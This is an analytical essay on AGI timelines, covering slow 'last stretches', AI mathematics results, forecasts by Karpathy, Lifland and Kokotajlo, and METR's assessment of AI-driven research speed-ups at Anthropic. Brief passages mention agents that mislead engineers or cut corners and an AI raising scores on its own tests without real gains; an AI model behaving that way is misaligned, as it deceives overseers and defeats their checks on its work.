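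Agents do less well on whole research projects. *The Life of a Negative Result* (2026) describes a test in which researchers from Princeton and elsewhere gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, but not the papers or their results. The agents had 120 hours per question to search the literature, run experiments and write a paper. When an agent submitted a draft it had itself rated a weak reject, the researchers gave it another 24 hours. They concluded that agents can do the engineering of AI research but struggle with other critical parts of it.

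This looks more like a shortage of feedback than a limit of present methods. Models do well where people have recorded how ideas turned out, and METR's ratings of the models' test designs have risen. But the shortage could last, because it takes a long time to confirm that a research direction is good.

### Work that AI cannot practise

Reed explains AI's uneven abilities by what models have had the chance to practise. Programmers have left an enormous public record of their actual work, in the form of code, while people in most other jobs have left only descriptions and advice. A model can write persuasively about strategy in the game Dominion and still play it badly, because its training rewarded advice that looked right, whether or not following it won games.

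He expects this to limit even an AI that has fully automated AI research, if it stays inside a data centre. Learning more from each example doesn't help when there are no examples. Simulations don't help much when success depends on what customers or voters want, because people reveal their preferences only when they choose. And an AI designing a better way of learning would need a variety of real problems to test its design. Without them, it would keep raising its scores on its own tests while gaining little real ability. Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people target it.

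Researchers could find a missing method suddenly, but AI would gain practice gradually, because companies would have to put it to work in one industry after another and collect the results. Reed therefore predicts that the last stretch will be slow even after AI research is automated.

Patel's June essay on learning on the job adds that even work that is easy to check can be hard to practise. Anyone can see whether an agent ordered the right item from a shop's website, but if a thousand agents went through the same checkout on Amazon, the company would block them. In coding, a thousand copies of an agent can attempt the same task in identical environments. Patel thinks this helps explain why AI had improved more slowly at using computers than at coding.

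| Work | Checking the result | Repeating the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | quick, by computer | thousands of times |
| Adding a feature to software | quick if the tests are good | thousands of times |
| Ordering from a website | quick | hard, unless developers copy the site |
| Winning an election | months | almost impossible |

Reed's argument is less convincing if AI becomes good at learning new work. Many people become competent within a year at work they have never done, such as running a company. An AI that learned as efficiently would need only a year of practice, and could share what it learned with all its copies. So the lack of practice is a lasting barrier mainly if continual learning stays unsolved. Reed replies that AI can't solve continual learning in isolation because it would lack varied problems, but a data centre could run thousands of video games. It is unknown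 whether an AI that learned new games quickly would also learn an office's unwritten rules quickly.

AI companies also have more practice for their models to learn from than Reed's isolated data centre would. Patel estimates that they spend 30% to 50% of their computing power on serving users, and that their models learn almost nothing from doing so.

### Mathematics from good student to the frontier

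Mathematics had a very fast last stretch. The early dates in the table come from Patel's November essay and Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Most of the later dates come from Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* and Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reported the 2026 Olympiad scores.

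| Date | What AI did |
|---|---|
| 2023 | could not reliably add four-digit numbers |
| July 2025 | won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students |
| November 2025 | slightly improved the best known answers to 23 of 67 research problems |
| May 2026 | settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known open problem |
| July 2026 | achieved perfect scores at the Olympiad |
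| September 2026 | solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether equations for fluid flow can break down |
| October 2026 | proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis |
| November 2026 | proved the Riemann hypothesis, with a mathematician |

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, had been open since 1859. AI proved it 16 months after winning an Olympiad gold medal. The medal came seven years after the first GPT model appeared in June 2018, so the time from the medal to the proof was about a fifth of the time from the first model to the medal, far less than the ninety-ninety rule would require.

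Hardly anyone forecast this. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. On 10 August 2026, about three months before the proof, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that Claude had tried to prove the hypothesis and failed, though it had raised the share of the relevant points known to obey it from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to being solved than it had been a week earlier.

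Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on the proof with Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). In his account, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he proposed combining two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, and Claude then "far outpaced" him near the end. So this result doesn't show that AI can choose its own approach.

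The speed was probably due in large part to checkable answers. Suppose a model finds a correct proof once in 1,000 attempts. In 3,000 attempts, it finds three on average and has a 95% chance of finding at least one. A program that rejects every wrong proof will pick out the correct ones. If the program accepts 1% of wrong proofs, about 30 wrong ones will pass along with the three correct ones, and a user who chooses one at random will be wrong ten times out of eleven. Developers also use such checkers in training.

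Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, and specialists confirmed it the next day. A referee reading 1,000 lines a day would have needed 47 years to read it. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196*.

But checkable answers don't guarantee that AI will master a field quickly. Anyone can see who won a game of chess or Go, yet programs took decades to get from beginner to champion. Mathematics had other advantages by 2025. It is done in text, a failed attempt uses only computing time, and models had already absorbed more of the literature than any person could read. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told Hindustan Times that the quasi-Riemann proof used many ideas people had toyed with but never combined. Patel thinks AI research has plenty of similar opportunities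 for a persistent searcher who knows several fields.

Tsvi cited models' poor performance on truly novel tasks as a sign that they lacked something basic, and Abram agreed that their proofs of new theorems usually contained elementary errors. Models have since proved theorems that experts had failed to prove for generations, which is evidence against this argument. Tsvi's point about how much data models need still holds.

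Proving theorems is also only part of mathematics. Patel quotes an essay by Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI companies care more about whether a method works than about theory. But if mastering mathematics requires what Ord describes, success would be slow to check. Patel and the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson discussed in an interview how it can take a century to find out whether a new concept was a breakthrough.

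The mathematical results are weak evidence that the last stretch will be short for work that nobody can check easily. In the same month as the Riemann proof, leading models fell short of Epoch AI's employee standard on every task, although these were public models and Alpöge used an internal one. Understanding AI raises the possibility that AI will solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. However, work can become easier to check. Lean made it practical to check proofs that no referee could read, and copies of websites could make it practical to check much office work.

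### What each side expects next

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives more than 50%. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040, but he expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

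Erdil's video-game forecast could come true even if AI still learns far more slowly than people do. AI might need the equivalent of several lifetimes of practice to beat each new game, which would leave the gap in learning as wide as before. The gap will have mostly closed if AI can beat a new game after a few hours of play, as a person might.

Reed's and Patel's forecasts conflict more directly. If a company automates its AI research and its models soon match experts at work the models have hardly practised, Reed is wrong. If the models keep improving only at the kinds of work the company has had them practise, Patel's date of 2030 is probably too early.

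| What to measure | If a new method is needed | If present methods are enough |
|---|---|---|
| How much an agent improves over six months in one job | little change between models, then a sudden rise | steady rise with each new model |
| Agreement with experts on research proposals | stays well below 77% | reaches 77% with more training and reasoning |
| Practice needed to master an unfamiliar game | stays far above a person's | falls steadily toward a person's |

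The first measurement would be the most informative, and a company could make it now by giving an agent and a new hire the same job, letting the agent keep whatever notes it liked, and comparing how much each had improved after six months. Repeating this with each new model would show whether newer agents were improving more over the same period, before anyone announced a new method.

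## The argument from slow finishes to late AGI

Many people who accept that AI is improving quickly still expect AGI to be a long way off, because they expect the end of the work to be slow. Their argument has four premises:

1. Technologies comparable to AGI usually had long last stretches.
2. AGI shares the features that made those stretches long.
3. AI is now entering its last stretch, not leaving it.
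4. The effort going into AI will not grow fast enough to offset the extra difficulty.

If all four premises are true, AGI will come later than current trends suggest. Someone who gives each premise a 70% chance and treats them as independent should give all four together a 24% chance. AGI could still be late for another reason, such as a shortage of chips.

The argument is a reason to predict a later date for AGI if the forecast is based on 50% time horizons, but not if it is based on 99% horizons, because that forecast already includes the slow finish.

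### Choosing the comparison

The claim that the last stretch is usually slow is too strong, because nobody has a fair sample of last stretches and the well-documented cases go both ways. AI's record is also mixed. Waymo took slightly longer to get from an impressive ride to a public service than it had taken to reach that ride. In chess and in proving theorems, the last stretch took about a fifth as long as the work before it. Whether people expect a slow or a fast finish for AGI will depend on whether they model it on driving or on mathematics.

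The slow cases deserve more weight than their number suggests, because AGI must be able to do virtually all cognitive work. Suppose this work falls into ten categories, each with a 20% chance of a long last stretch. The chance that at least one is slow depends on how much the categories have in common. It is 89% if they are independent, but 20% if the same advances finish all ten.

### One system for many tasks

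Patel suggested to Karpathy that self-driving took so long partly because engineers had to build robust perception and common sense from scratch. A language model already has some of both. If a man in the road waves traffic to one side, the model may understand the gesture without special training. Moving AI into a new profession might then be like moving a working robotaxi to a new city. Karpathy agreed that the models are more general, and thought a special-purpose system might even be harder to build. But he questioned how much the models can do without special training, because they still make many mistakes and have many gaps.

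A simple model shows why generality matters. Suppose all cognitive work draws on 20 abilities, every task needs three of them, and every combination of three is equally common.

| Abilities AI has | Share of tasks it can do |
|---|---|
| 10 | 11% |
| 16 | 49% |
| 18 | 72% |
| 19 | 85% |
| 20 | 100% |

If developers add one ability a year, AI takes 16 years to become able to do about half the tasks and only four more to become able to do the rest. This is the opposite of a slow finish, and it happens because each late ability is the last one that many tasks require. General abilities remove many small delays, but there is still a risk of one large delay. If the twentieth ability needs a new method that takes ten years to find, 15% of tasks stay out of reach for those ten years.

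In October 2025 AI seemed less general than its developers had hoped. Patel pointed out that companies were paying for it overwhelmingly to write code. He also said that his friend Andy Matuschak had tried worked examples, extra training and retrieval of relevant text, but still couldn't get models to write flashcards he liked, even though the task involved only text. AI has since spread to much more work. Yet nobody outside the AI companies knows how much training models on work that a computer can check improves their performance on work that it can't, and in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin still lists this among the biggest open questions.

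### Cheap copies and a lower bar

Copying a model is far cheaper than building another robotaxi, though running the copies still costs money. Wiblin cites a Redwood Research analysis in which AI cost about 3% as much as a person on METR's tasks.

Easy copying mainly affects how fast AI spreads once it can do a job, so it does little to bring forward the first AGI. It does help engineers find rare faults, because many copies build up hours of use quickly. But somebody still has to notice each fault, and an important risk missing from a report is much harder to notice than a program crash.

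AGI also doesn't have to be as reliable as a driverless car. It must match human experts, who make frequent mistakes in many jobs, while human drivers have only about four injury crashes per million miles. Employers may demand more of AI than of people, and Karpathy expects laws, insurance and public hostility to slow AI down as they slowed driverless cars. These obstacles would delay the use of AGI more than its invention.

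AGI shares some of the features that slowed the development of self-driving cars, above all the many rare situations a system must handle, but it doesn't require building a vehicle for each copy of the system.

### Whether human level is an endpoint

Many slow finishes occur near a limit, such as 100% on a test or the last unread letter of a genome. Human ability is usually not such a limit. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared AI to a train that will probably rush through the human station without stopping. Chess programs improved about as fast after they passed the best human players as they had on average before.

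Progress might slow near human level partly because language models start by imitating text people have written. Good examples become scarcer as a model approaches the best human work, and there are none beyond it. A model that learns by trial and error, with a computer checking its answers, can keep improving beyond that level. The slowdown is therefore most plausible in work that nobody can check quickly.

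The definition of AGI also creates an endpoint, because the share of tasks at which AI matches experts cannot exceed 100%, whereas skill at chess can rise indefinitely. AI reaches human level at different times in different kinds of work. It has passed that level at proving theorems but has yet to reach it at editing videos, if Patel is right about his own job. AI becomes AGI only when it reaches human level in the last few kinds of work. If there were ten kinds and AI reached human level in one each year, it would have had nine years to improve further at the first by the time it reached the last. An AI that only just qualified as AGI would therefore already be far better than people at most things.

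### Telling 90% from 50%

Steve Newman, now of the Golden Gate Institute for AI, argued in 2023 that people discover how hard some problems are only as they get closer to solving them. A driverless car that can't stay in its lane never drives far enough for its engineers to learn about windblown rubbish, and one that can't handle rubbish won't get far enough to meet many fire crews. Newman knew of nobody who had predicted that people would put traffic cones on the cars' bonnets to confuse them.

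Suppose a team starts with a list of 100 problems, solves ten a year, and discovers one new problem for every two it solves. After nine years it has solved 90 and the list has grown to 145, so the team thinks it is 62% finished and has five and a half years to go. But solving the remaining 55 will reveal more. The total will eventually reach 200, so the team is only 45% finished and needs another eleven years.

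The team could have worked this out from its own records. If each solved problem reveals *g* new ones on average, and *R* problems are on the list now, the number left to solve is

*R*/(1 − *g*)

Here that is 55/0.5 = 110. If *g* reaches 1, the list never gets shorter.

Researchers could apply a similar test to AI by asking two groups of employers to make separate lists of 100 kinds of work that AI cannot do. If 80 appear on both lists, there are probably about 100 × 100/80 = 125 in all. If only 10 do, there are probably about 1,000. Both groups would tend to list the most obvious failures, so the true totals would be higher than these estimates.

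Obstacles can also turn out to matter less than people thought. Coding agents became widely useful in December 2025, although Wiblin could see no progress on continual learning or the other abilities that sceptics had said were missing. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports a lower requirement for an Automated Coder, which is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo had thought this would need an 80% time horizon of three years, but he cut that to one year after seeing Claude Opus 4.6. If horizons double every four months, as he estimated, this change alone brings his expected date for an Automated Coder forward by about six months.

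How close AI seems to the finish depends heavily on what it has to do. Wiblin collected these results in July 2026.

| Work | Best result |
|---|---|
| Well-specified tasks from 44 professions | graders preferred the human answer less than 5% of the time |
| Running a simulated vending machine business | about $10,000, against over $60,000 for a good human player |
| A month of office work, with every requirement met | about 3% of tasks |

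The graders in the first row were AI models, so human graders might have been less impressed. Even so, AI seems to be finishing the last stretch on well-specified tasks but not to have reached it on month-long ones. AI has also managed real businesses. One of them, a café in Stockholm, served customers, but its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months, and the AI ordered 120 eggs although the café had no way to cook them. Wiblin thinks AI is improving at messy work like this, but he knows of no test that could show whether its performance on such work is catching up with its performance on tidy tasks.

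Forecasters who have estimated the distance have been extremely uncertain. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated the 80% time horizon AI would need on METR's tasks to code better than a company's best engineers. Lifland's 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years. AI's time horizon was then 15 minutes, so it needed between 9 and 23 doublings. By April 2026 it had reached about 4 hours, which is four doublings. The progress was known, but it could have been anywhere from 17% to 43% of the distance because the endpoint was so uncertain.

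Christiano wrote in March 2026 that there were no longer strong quantitative signs against AI transforming the world soon, and that people were "flying blind". Newman, who in 2023 had expected AGI to be decades away, told his institute's conference in October 2026 that no single person could make sense of developments any longer. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser 2026) quotes him and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who said at the same conference that "long timelines aren't what they used to be".

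### What the ninety-ninety rule predicts

Read literally, the ninety-ninety rule turns this uncertainty into dates that are decades apart. If the first 90% of the work began in year *S* and ended in year *M*, the rest takes as long again, and AGI arrives in

*M* + (*M* − *S*)

The work could have begun in 1956, with the workshop that gave AI its name; in 2012, when a neural network won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin; or in 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3. The last column is calculated as if AI were only half finished in 2026 and continued at the same average pace until it reached 90%.

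| Work began | AGI if AI was 90% done in 2022 | AGI if 90% done in 2026 | AGI if 50% done in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 2088 | 2096 | 2208 |
| 2012 | 2032 | 2040 | 2062 |
| 2020 | 2024 | 2032 | 2042 |

One of the nine dates has already passed. Mistaking 50% for 90% shifts the date in the 2012 row by 22 years, which is more than the disagreement between most forecasters. The assumption that the last tenth takes exactly as long as the rest is no better founded. In the engineering cases with known dates, the last stretch took from 0.2 times as long as the rest, for chess, to 3.4 times as long, for one way of dating self-driving cars. If AI began in 2012 and was 90% done in 2026, those ratios put AGI between about 2029 and 2074.

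None of this makes 2040 an unreasonable guess. But somebody who believes in 2040 needs another reason for it.

### Karpathy's decade

Karpathy's October 2025 forecast is the best-known one that allows for a last stretch. He told Patel that agents would take about a decade to become good enough to hire like an employee or an intern. He said that agents at the time lacked intelligence, couldn't use computers well and didn't remember what people told them. By AGI he meant a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person, though he accepted that most people now leave out physical work. Roytburg (2025) reports in *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?* that Karpathy considered his forecast five to ten times more pessimistic than many public predictions, but still called ten years "a very bullish timeline for AGI".

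Karpathy's estimate of a decade was an intuition. He averaged out what he had seen in about 15 years of watching how AI predictions turned out, and his sense that the remaining problems were solvable but hard. His march of nines pushed him toward longer forecasts, but it can't account for the whole ten years. At Tesla's pace of two or three nines of reliability in five years, a decade would add four to six, which is more than most jobs require, so much of the wait must come from developing abilities that agents lacked altogether.

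His view of agents changed within about two months. In October he had preferred to write code himself with autocomplete. In December he went from writing 80% of his code to delegating 80% of it to agents, and by March 2026 he said he had hardly typed a line since (Fortune, 2026). According to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*, an agent built him a video analysis dashboard in 30 minutes, which would have taken a weekend three months earlier. He still thought agents needed human direction, judgement and taste. Earlier that winter he had warned that they made subtle conceptual errors and relied on wrong assumptions without checking them, The Decoder reported.

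In May, Karpathy joined Anthropic to use Claude to speed up research on training new models (Alberto 2026, *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic*). By October he was describing work that would have taken leading experts years and now took weeks, though he thought most professionals still saw only a modest benefit (Business Today, *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*). He did not give a new date for AGI in any of these remarks.

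Fourteen months into the decade, his date could still be right. But his near-term expectations were too low, at least for programming. He handed over most of his coding to agents before anyone had solved continual learning, which he had listed among the things they lacked. Continual learning may still be necessary for AGI.

### The list of gaps behind *AI 2027*

Lifland and Jurkovic allowed more explicitly for the last stretch in April 2025, in one of the forecasts behind the scenario *AI 2027*. They forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder, a lower bar than AGI. A company meets that bar if it can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, with each agent doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

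They started from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with automatic scoring. They counted it as saturated at a score of 1.5, about what they thought the best person could get in eight hours per task. The best model scored roughly 0.6, and an S-shaped curve fitted to past scores reached 1.5 sometime in 2026. They then listed what a model with that score would still lack and estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates.

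| Gap (median months) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or detailed instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything they had not thought of | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
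| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The second-to-last row quantifies Newman's point. FutureSearch reserved a fifth of its total for unknown gaps, and Jurkovic less than a tenth. The medians also don't show that some gaps could take much longer. Lifland's median for working without tests or detailed instructions was 6 months, but his 80% interval ran from 0.8 to 45 months, and the average of the distribution he used is about 21 months.

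This method is clearer than the ninety-ninety rule because a critic can dispute one row at a time. Its weakness is that the gaps left on a list tend to be the ones nobody measures well. Developers can train models directly toward anything they can measure, so the remaining gaps will probably close more slowly than past progress on benchmarks suggests.

The method gave median dates of December 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. The following month Lifland moved his median to March 2030, mainly to allow for diminishing returns to research. Those dates are still in the future, but the largest gap has been closing faster than he expected. AI's 80% time horizon on METR's tasks doubled about every 3.5 months between February 2025 and April 2026, compared with his median estimate of 4.5 months. The horizon would reach one working month, the length his first gap required,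 around November 2027 at the faster rate and April 2028 at the slower one. But Naam's figures from inside OpenAI and Google are a good reason not to rely on METR's trend alone.

Lifland has since turned to other methods. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain that nobody knows what time horizon would be enough to automate coding, or whether any finite one would. They prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, which measures how much faster engineers at AI companies work with AI. This partly avoids the problem of unknown gaps, because the measured speedup already reflects whatever AI can't do. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report that by November they expected AI that could replace even the best human researchers to arrive in 2027.

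That change had more to do with how fast companies might close the gaps than with which gaps were on the list. Lifland's 42.5 months are months of progress at the 2024 rate. If AI research ran twice as fast throughout, closing the same gaps would take about 21 months, and at five times the speed, less than nine.

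## Whether takeoff comes before or after the last stretch

How quickly companies close the remaining gaps depends on when AI starts to speed up AI research, and there are three possible orders.

Takeoff could come before the last stretch. In that case, AI would speed up research while it still lacked some abilities, such as learning on the job, and the faster research would then supply them. The last stretch would be much shorter than past progress suggests.

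The last stretch could come before takeoff. If research needs every ability, AI that lacks even one would leave research close to its old pace. People would have to wait through the whole delay, and takeoff would begin only when almost no abilities were missing.

Or the two could overlap, with each new ability speeding up research a little more and so bringing the next one closer.

### Sixty months of research

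A commenter on Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, guessed that people without AI help might need about five years to get from AI that can fully automate research engineering to AI that can automate all AI research. If the last stretch would take 60 months without AI help, a steady 2x research speed-up would shorten it to 30 months.

Now suppose the speed-up starts at 2x and its excess over 1x doubles every five months, so that it reaches 3x after five months and 5x after ten. After *t* months the speed-up is 1 + 2^(*t*/5), and the amount of research completed, in unaided months, is

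*t* + (5/ln 2) × (2^(*t*/5) − 1)

This reaches 60 after about 14 months.

| Research speed-up | Months needed |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| 1.1x throughout | 55 |
| 2x throughout | 30 |
| Starts at 2x and grows, but never exceeds 3x | 21 |
| Starts at 2x and grows, but never exceeds 5x | 16 |
| Starts at 2x and grows without limit | 14 |

A cap on the speed-up would lengthen the last stretch only if it were low. Without a cap, research is going a little over 8 times as fast when the stretch ends, so a cap of 10x would change nothing, while a cap of 2x would double the wait. It may well be true that research could never go 50 times as fast, but that is no reason to expect a longer stretch.

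The other assumptions matter less than whether research accelerates before the end of the stretch. If the excess doubles every ten months instead of every five, the stretch takes 19 months. If the stretch would take 120 months of unaided research instead of 60, accelerating research finishes it in between 19 and 20 months. Once research is accelerating, a forecaster can be badly wrong about how much work is left and still miss the date by only months.

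### Why research could speed up early

A laboratory needs AI that can do AI research, not AI that can do everything, and people can cover for whatever that AI lacks. GPT-6 may be unable to edit Patel's videos, but training runs don't depend on video editing. METR (2026) made a related point when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which it thought had missed the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

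Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, has examined whether such a speed-up could feed itself through better software alone, with no new chips. The answer depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Let *r* be the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort ever spent on it doubles. If AI does all the research, a doubling in efficiency also doubles the amount of research that the same chips can do. Each doubling then takes

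2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before.

If the first doubling takes four months and *r* is 2, five doublings take 11 months, each faster than the last. If *r* is 1, they take 20 months. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and the five take more than ten years. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated for Forethought that such an explosion had about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into the same period.

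The calculation starts after AI has already taken over AI research. It is a strong argument that takeoff would be fast once it began, but it supports takeoff coming before the last stretch only if AI can master research before it masters other work.

### Why it might not

The opposite order is most plausible if the missing ability is something researchers use all the time. Suppose a research project has four equally long parts: choosing what to try, writing code, running experiments and interpreting results. AI that codes instantly makes the project 1.33 times as fast, and AI that also interprets the results instantly makes it twice as fast. If AI can't choose what to try, research taste becomes a weak link, and the company's progress depends on how fast its best researchers can think.

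Daniel Paleka, an AI researcher, has made a case that AI will automate AI research slowly and other work quickly. One reason to expect this is that most jobs have a fixed standard and many people who do them. An AI that handles insurance claims as well as a good clerk has met the standard, and it can practise on millions of claims. Frontier research has far fewer practitioners, and the standard rises whenever a rival does better. When AI takes over one part of the research, researchers also move to the parts it can't do, so the work left to automate is always hard.

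However, AI companies know their own work better than anyone else's and have the most to gain from automating it. Much of that work is also text and code that a computer can check, and AI went from Olympiad problems to the Riemann hypothesis in 16 months under the same conditions. The stretch-first view seems stronger as a warning about one ability, taste, than as a prediction about research as a whole.

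### Speed-up and completion together

Paul Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* gave the best-known argument that takeoff overlaps with the last stretch. He argued that before anyone builds AI that transforms research, somebody will have built slightly worse AI that has already had a large effect. He called this a slow takeoff, though it means faster change in the years before AI transforms research. He defined it as world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

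Christiano also answered an argument for a sudden jump at the end. By Amdahl's law, if AI can instantly do a share *p* of research, output is multiplied by 1/(1 − *p*), which grows without limit as *p* nears 1. Taken literally, the formula implies that the machines produce nothing if one person's small contribution is missing, and an enormous amount once they can supply it themselves. Christiano thought it far more likely that the first machines able to do the whole job alone would do it badly. People working with them would help them do it better, but that help would matter a little less each year until losing it made no noticeable difference.

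Davidson modeled this process in 2023 using effective computing power, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. His central guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need about 10,000 times as much of it as AI able to do 20% of them, weighted by economic value. As AI crosses that gap, it does more of the research on chips and software, so progress speeds up. According to a summary quoted by a reader of Astral Codex Ten (2023), he predicted that going from 20% to 100% would take about three years, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow less than a year later. The summary referred to all human jobs, and the reader asked whether they included climbing into a loft to find a leak that no plumber had been able to find. The model covers only cognitive work, so it doesn't predict that AI would do physical jobs like this.

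A simplified version shows how much time an overlap can save. If AI does part of the research instantly, progress that would take people a month unaided takes only the fraction of a month needed for the rest. Suppose AI does half of the research at the start of the 60-month stretch, and its share rises in step with progress until it does all of it at the end. The share left to people averages 25%, so the stretch takes 15 months. The first half takes 11 months and the second half takes 4, the reverse of the ninety-ninety rule. If a tenth of the research still needs people at the end, the total is only 18 months.

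Those 15 months are close to the 14 in the earlier example, but both depend on research being twice as fast at the start. Without that initial speedup, the first few years of an overlap look much more like stretch first.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project has combined these effects in a forecasting model. Greater effective computing power lets AI do more coding, which speeds up research, which raises effective computing power again. Unlike most such models, it includes an explicit assumption about the last stretch, which is how much coding tasks vary in difficulty. If most tasks are about equally hard, AI becomes able to do nearly all of them at once. If a few are much harder than the rest, AI can do most tasks long before it can do those few.

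The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as AI becomes more capable. The AI Futures Project sets the ceiling of this curve above 100%, so the curve reaches 100% at a definite level of capability, and the real share stops there. If the ceiling were exactly 100%, the curve would approach it without ever reaching it. People would then always remain better at some important coding tasks, which the project's forecasters consider unrealistic.

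How far above 100% the ceiling lies has a large effect on the finish. With capability *x* in suitable units and a ceiling *L*, a standard curve of this kind is

share = *L*/(1 + e^(−*x*))

| Ceiling | Capability needed to go from 50% to 90% | From 90% to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 110% | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 101% | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 100.1% | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| 100% | 2.2 | no finite amount |

These ceilings are only illustrations. The last tenth takes half as much improvement as the stretch from 50% to 90% if the ceiling is 110%, and twice as much if it is 100.1%. The curves have almost the same shape until AI can do most tasks, so it is hard to tell from early data which one fits. This part of the model therefore depends heavily on judgement.

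Since August 2026 the forecasters have preferred to anchor the model to coding uplift. A simple version uses three estimates, for which Daniel Kokotajlo's medians were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months for the excess over 1x, and an uplift of 20x when AI becomes an Automated Coder. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

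The requirement is 32x in the full model, partly because the model does not account for AI doing some coding tasks less efficiently than people. Using 32x instead of 20x delays the date by less than four months. The required time horizon was far less certain.

The growth rate is the weak point. Surveys of Anthropic's staff showed uplift rising from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, which would mean that the excess over 1x doubled every two months. Kokotajlo used a slower rate, partly because the later model was above the company's long-term trend and partly because he deferred to colleagues who thought growth was slower. Outside estimates of the uplift were lower. Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.4x at the start of 2026 and 1.6x a few months later. A METR study had found a speed-up of between 1.04x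 and 1.2x, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part.

Coding uplift also overstates how much research as a whole speeds up. If coding takes half of a researcher's time, a 20x coding uplift makes the whole job only 1.9 times as fast. An Automated Coder could therefore arrive well before takeoff, with research taste still limiting the rest of the work.

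The August version slowed the model's takeoff somewhat by accounting for training, since a company has to train a new AI model before it benefits from a better algorithm. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, worried about further sequential steps that no mathematical model would include. In a quarter of his simulations, he set a minimum of six months between an Automated Coder and AGI. He also pointed out that good coding ability may not be enough. If engineers have to keep checking whether an agent has misled them or cut corners, trustworthiness could become the limiting factor, and uplift would grow more slowly.

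New evidence moved the forecasts gradually for most of 2026, until METR published its findings from inside Anthropic. In the spring, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because time horizons were growing faster than they had thought. The August update made the dates slightly earlier.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

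METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether the company's progress had accelerated, how much of the acceleration was due to AI, and whether anything was about to stop it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and headcount, and internal staff surveys, and that they interviewed about 15 people. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

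The main measurement used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The two estimates in the middle of the table come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

| What METR estimated | Result |
|---|---|
| Growth of Anthropic's index since October 2025, compared with before | 1.9x (95% confidence interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| The same, with other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1x to 2.9x |
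| The same, with models from all developers | 1.4x |
| Overall pace on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | about 2x, possibly nearer 1.3x or 3x |

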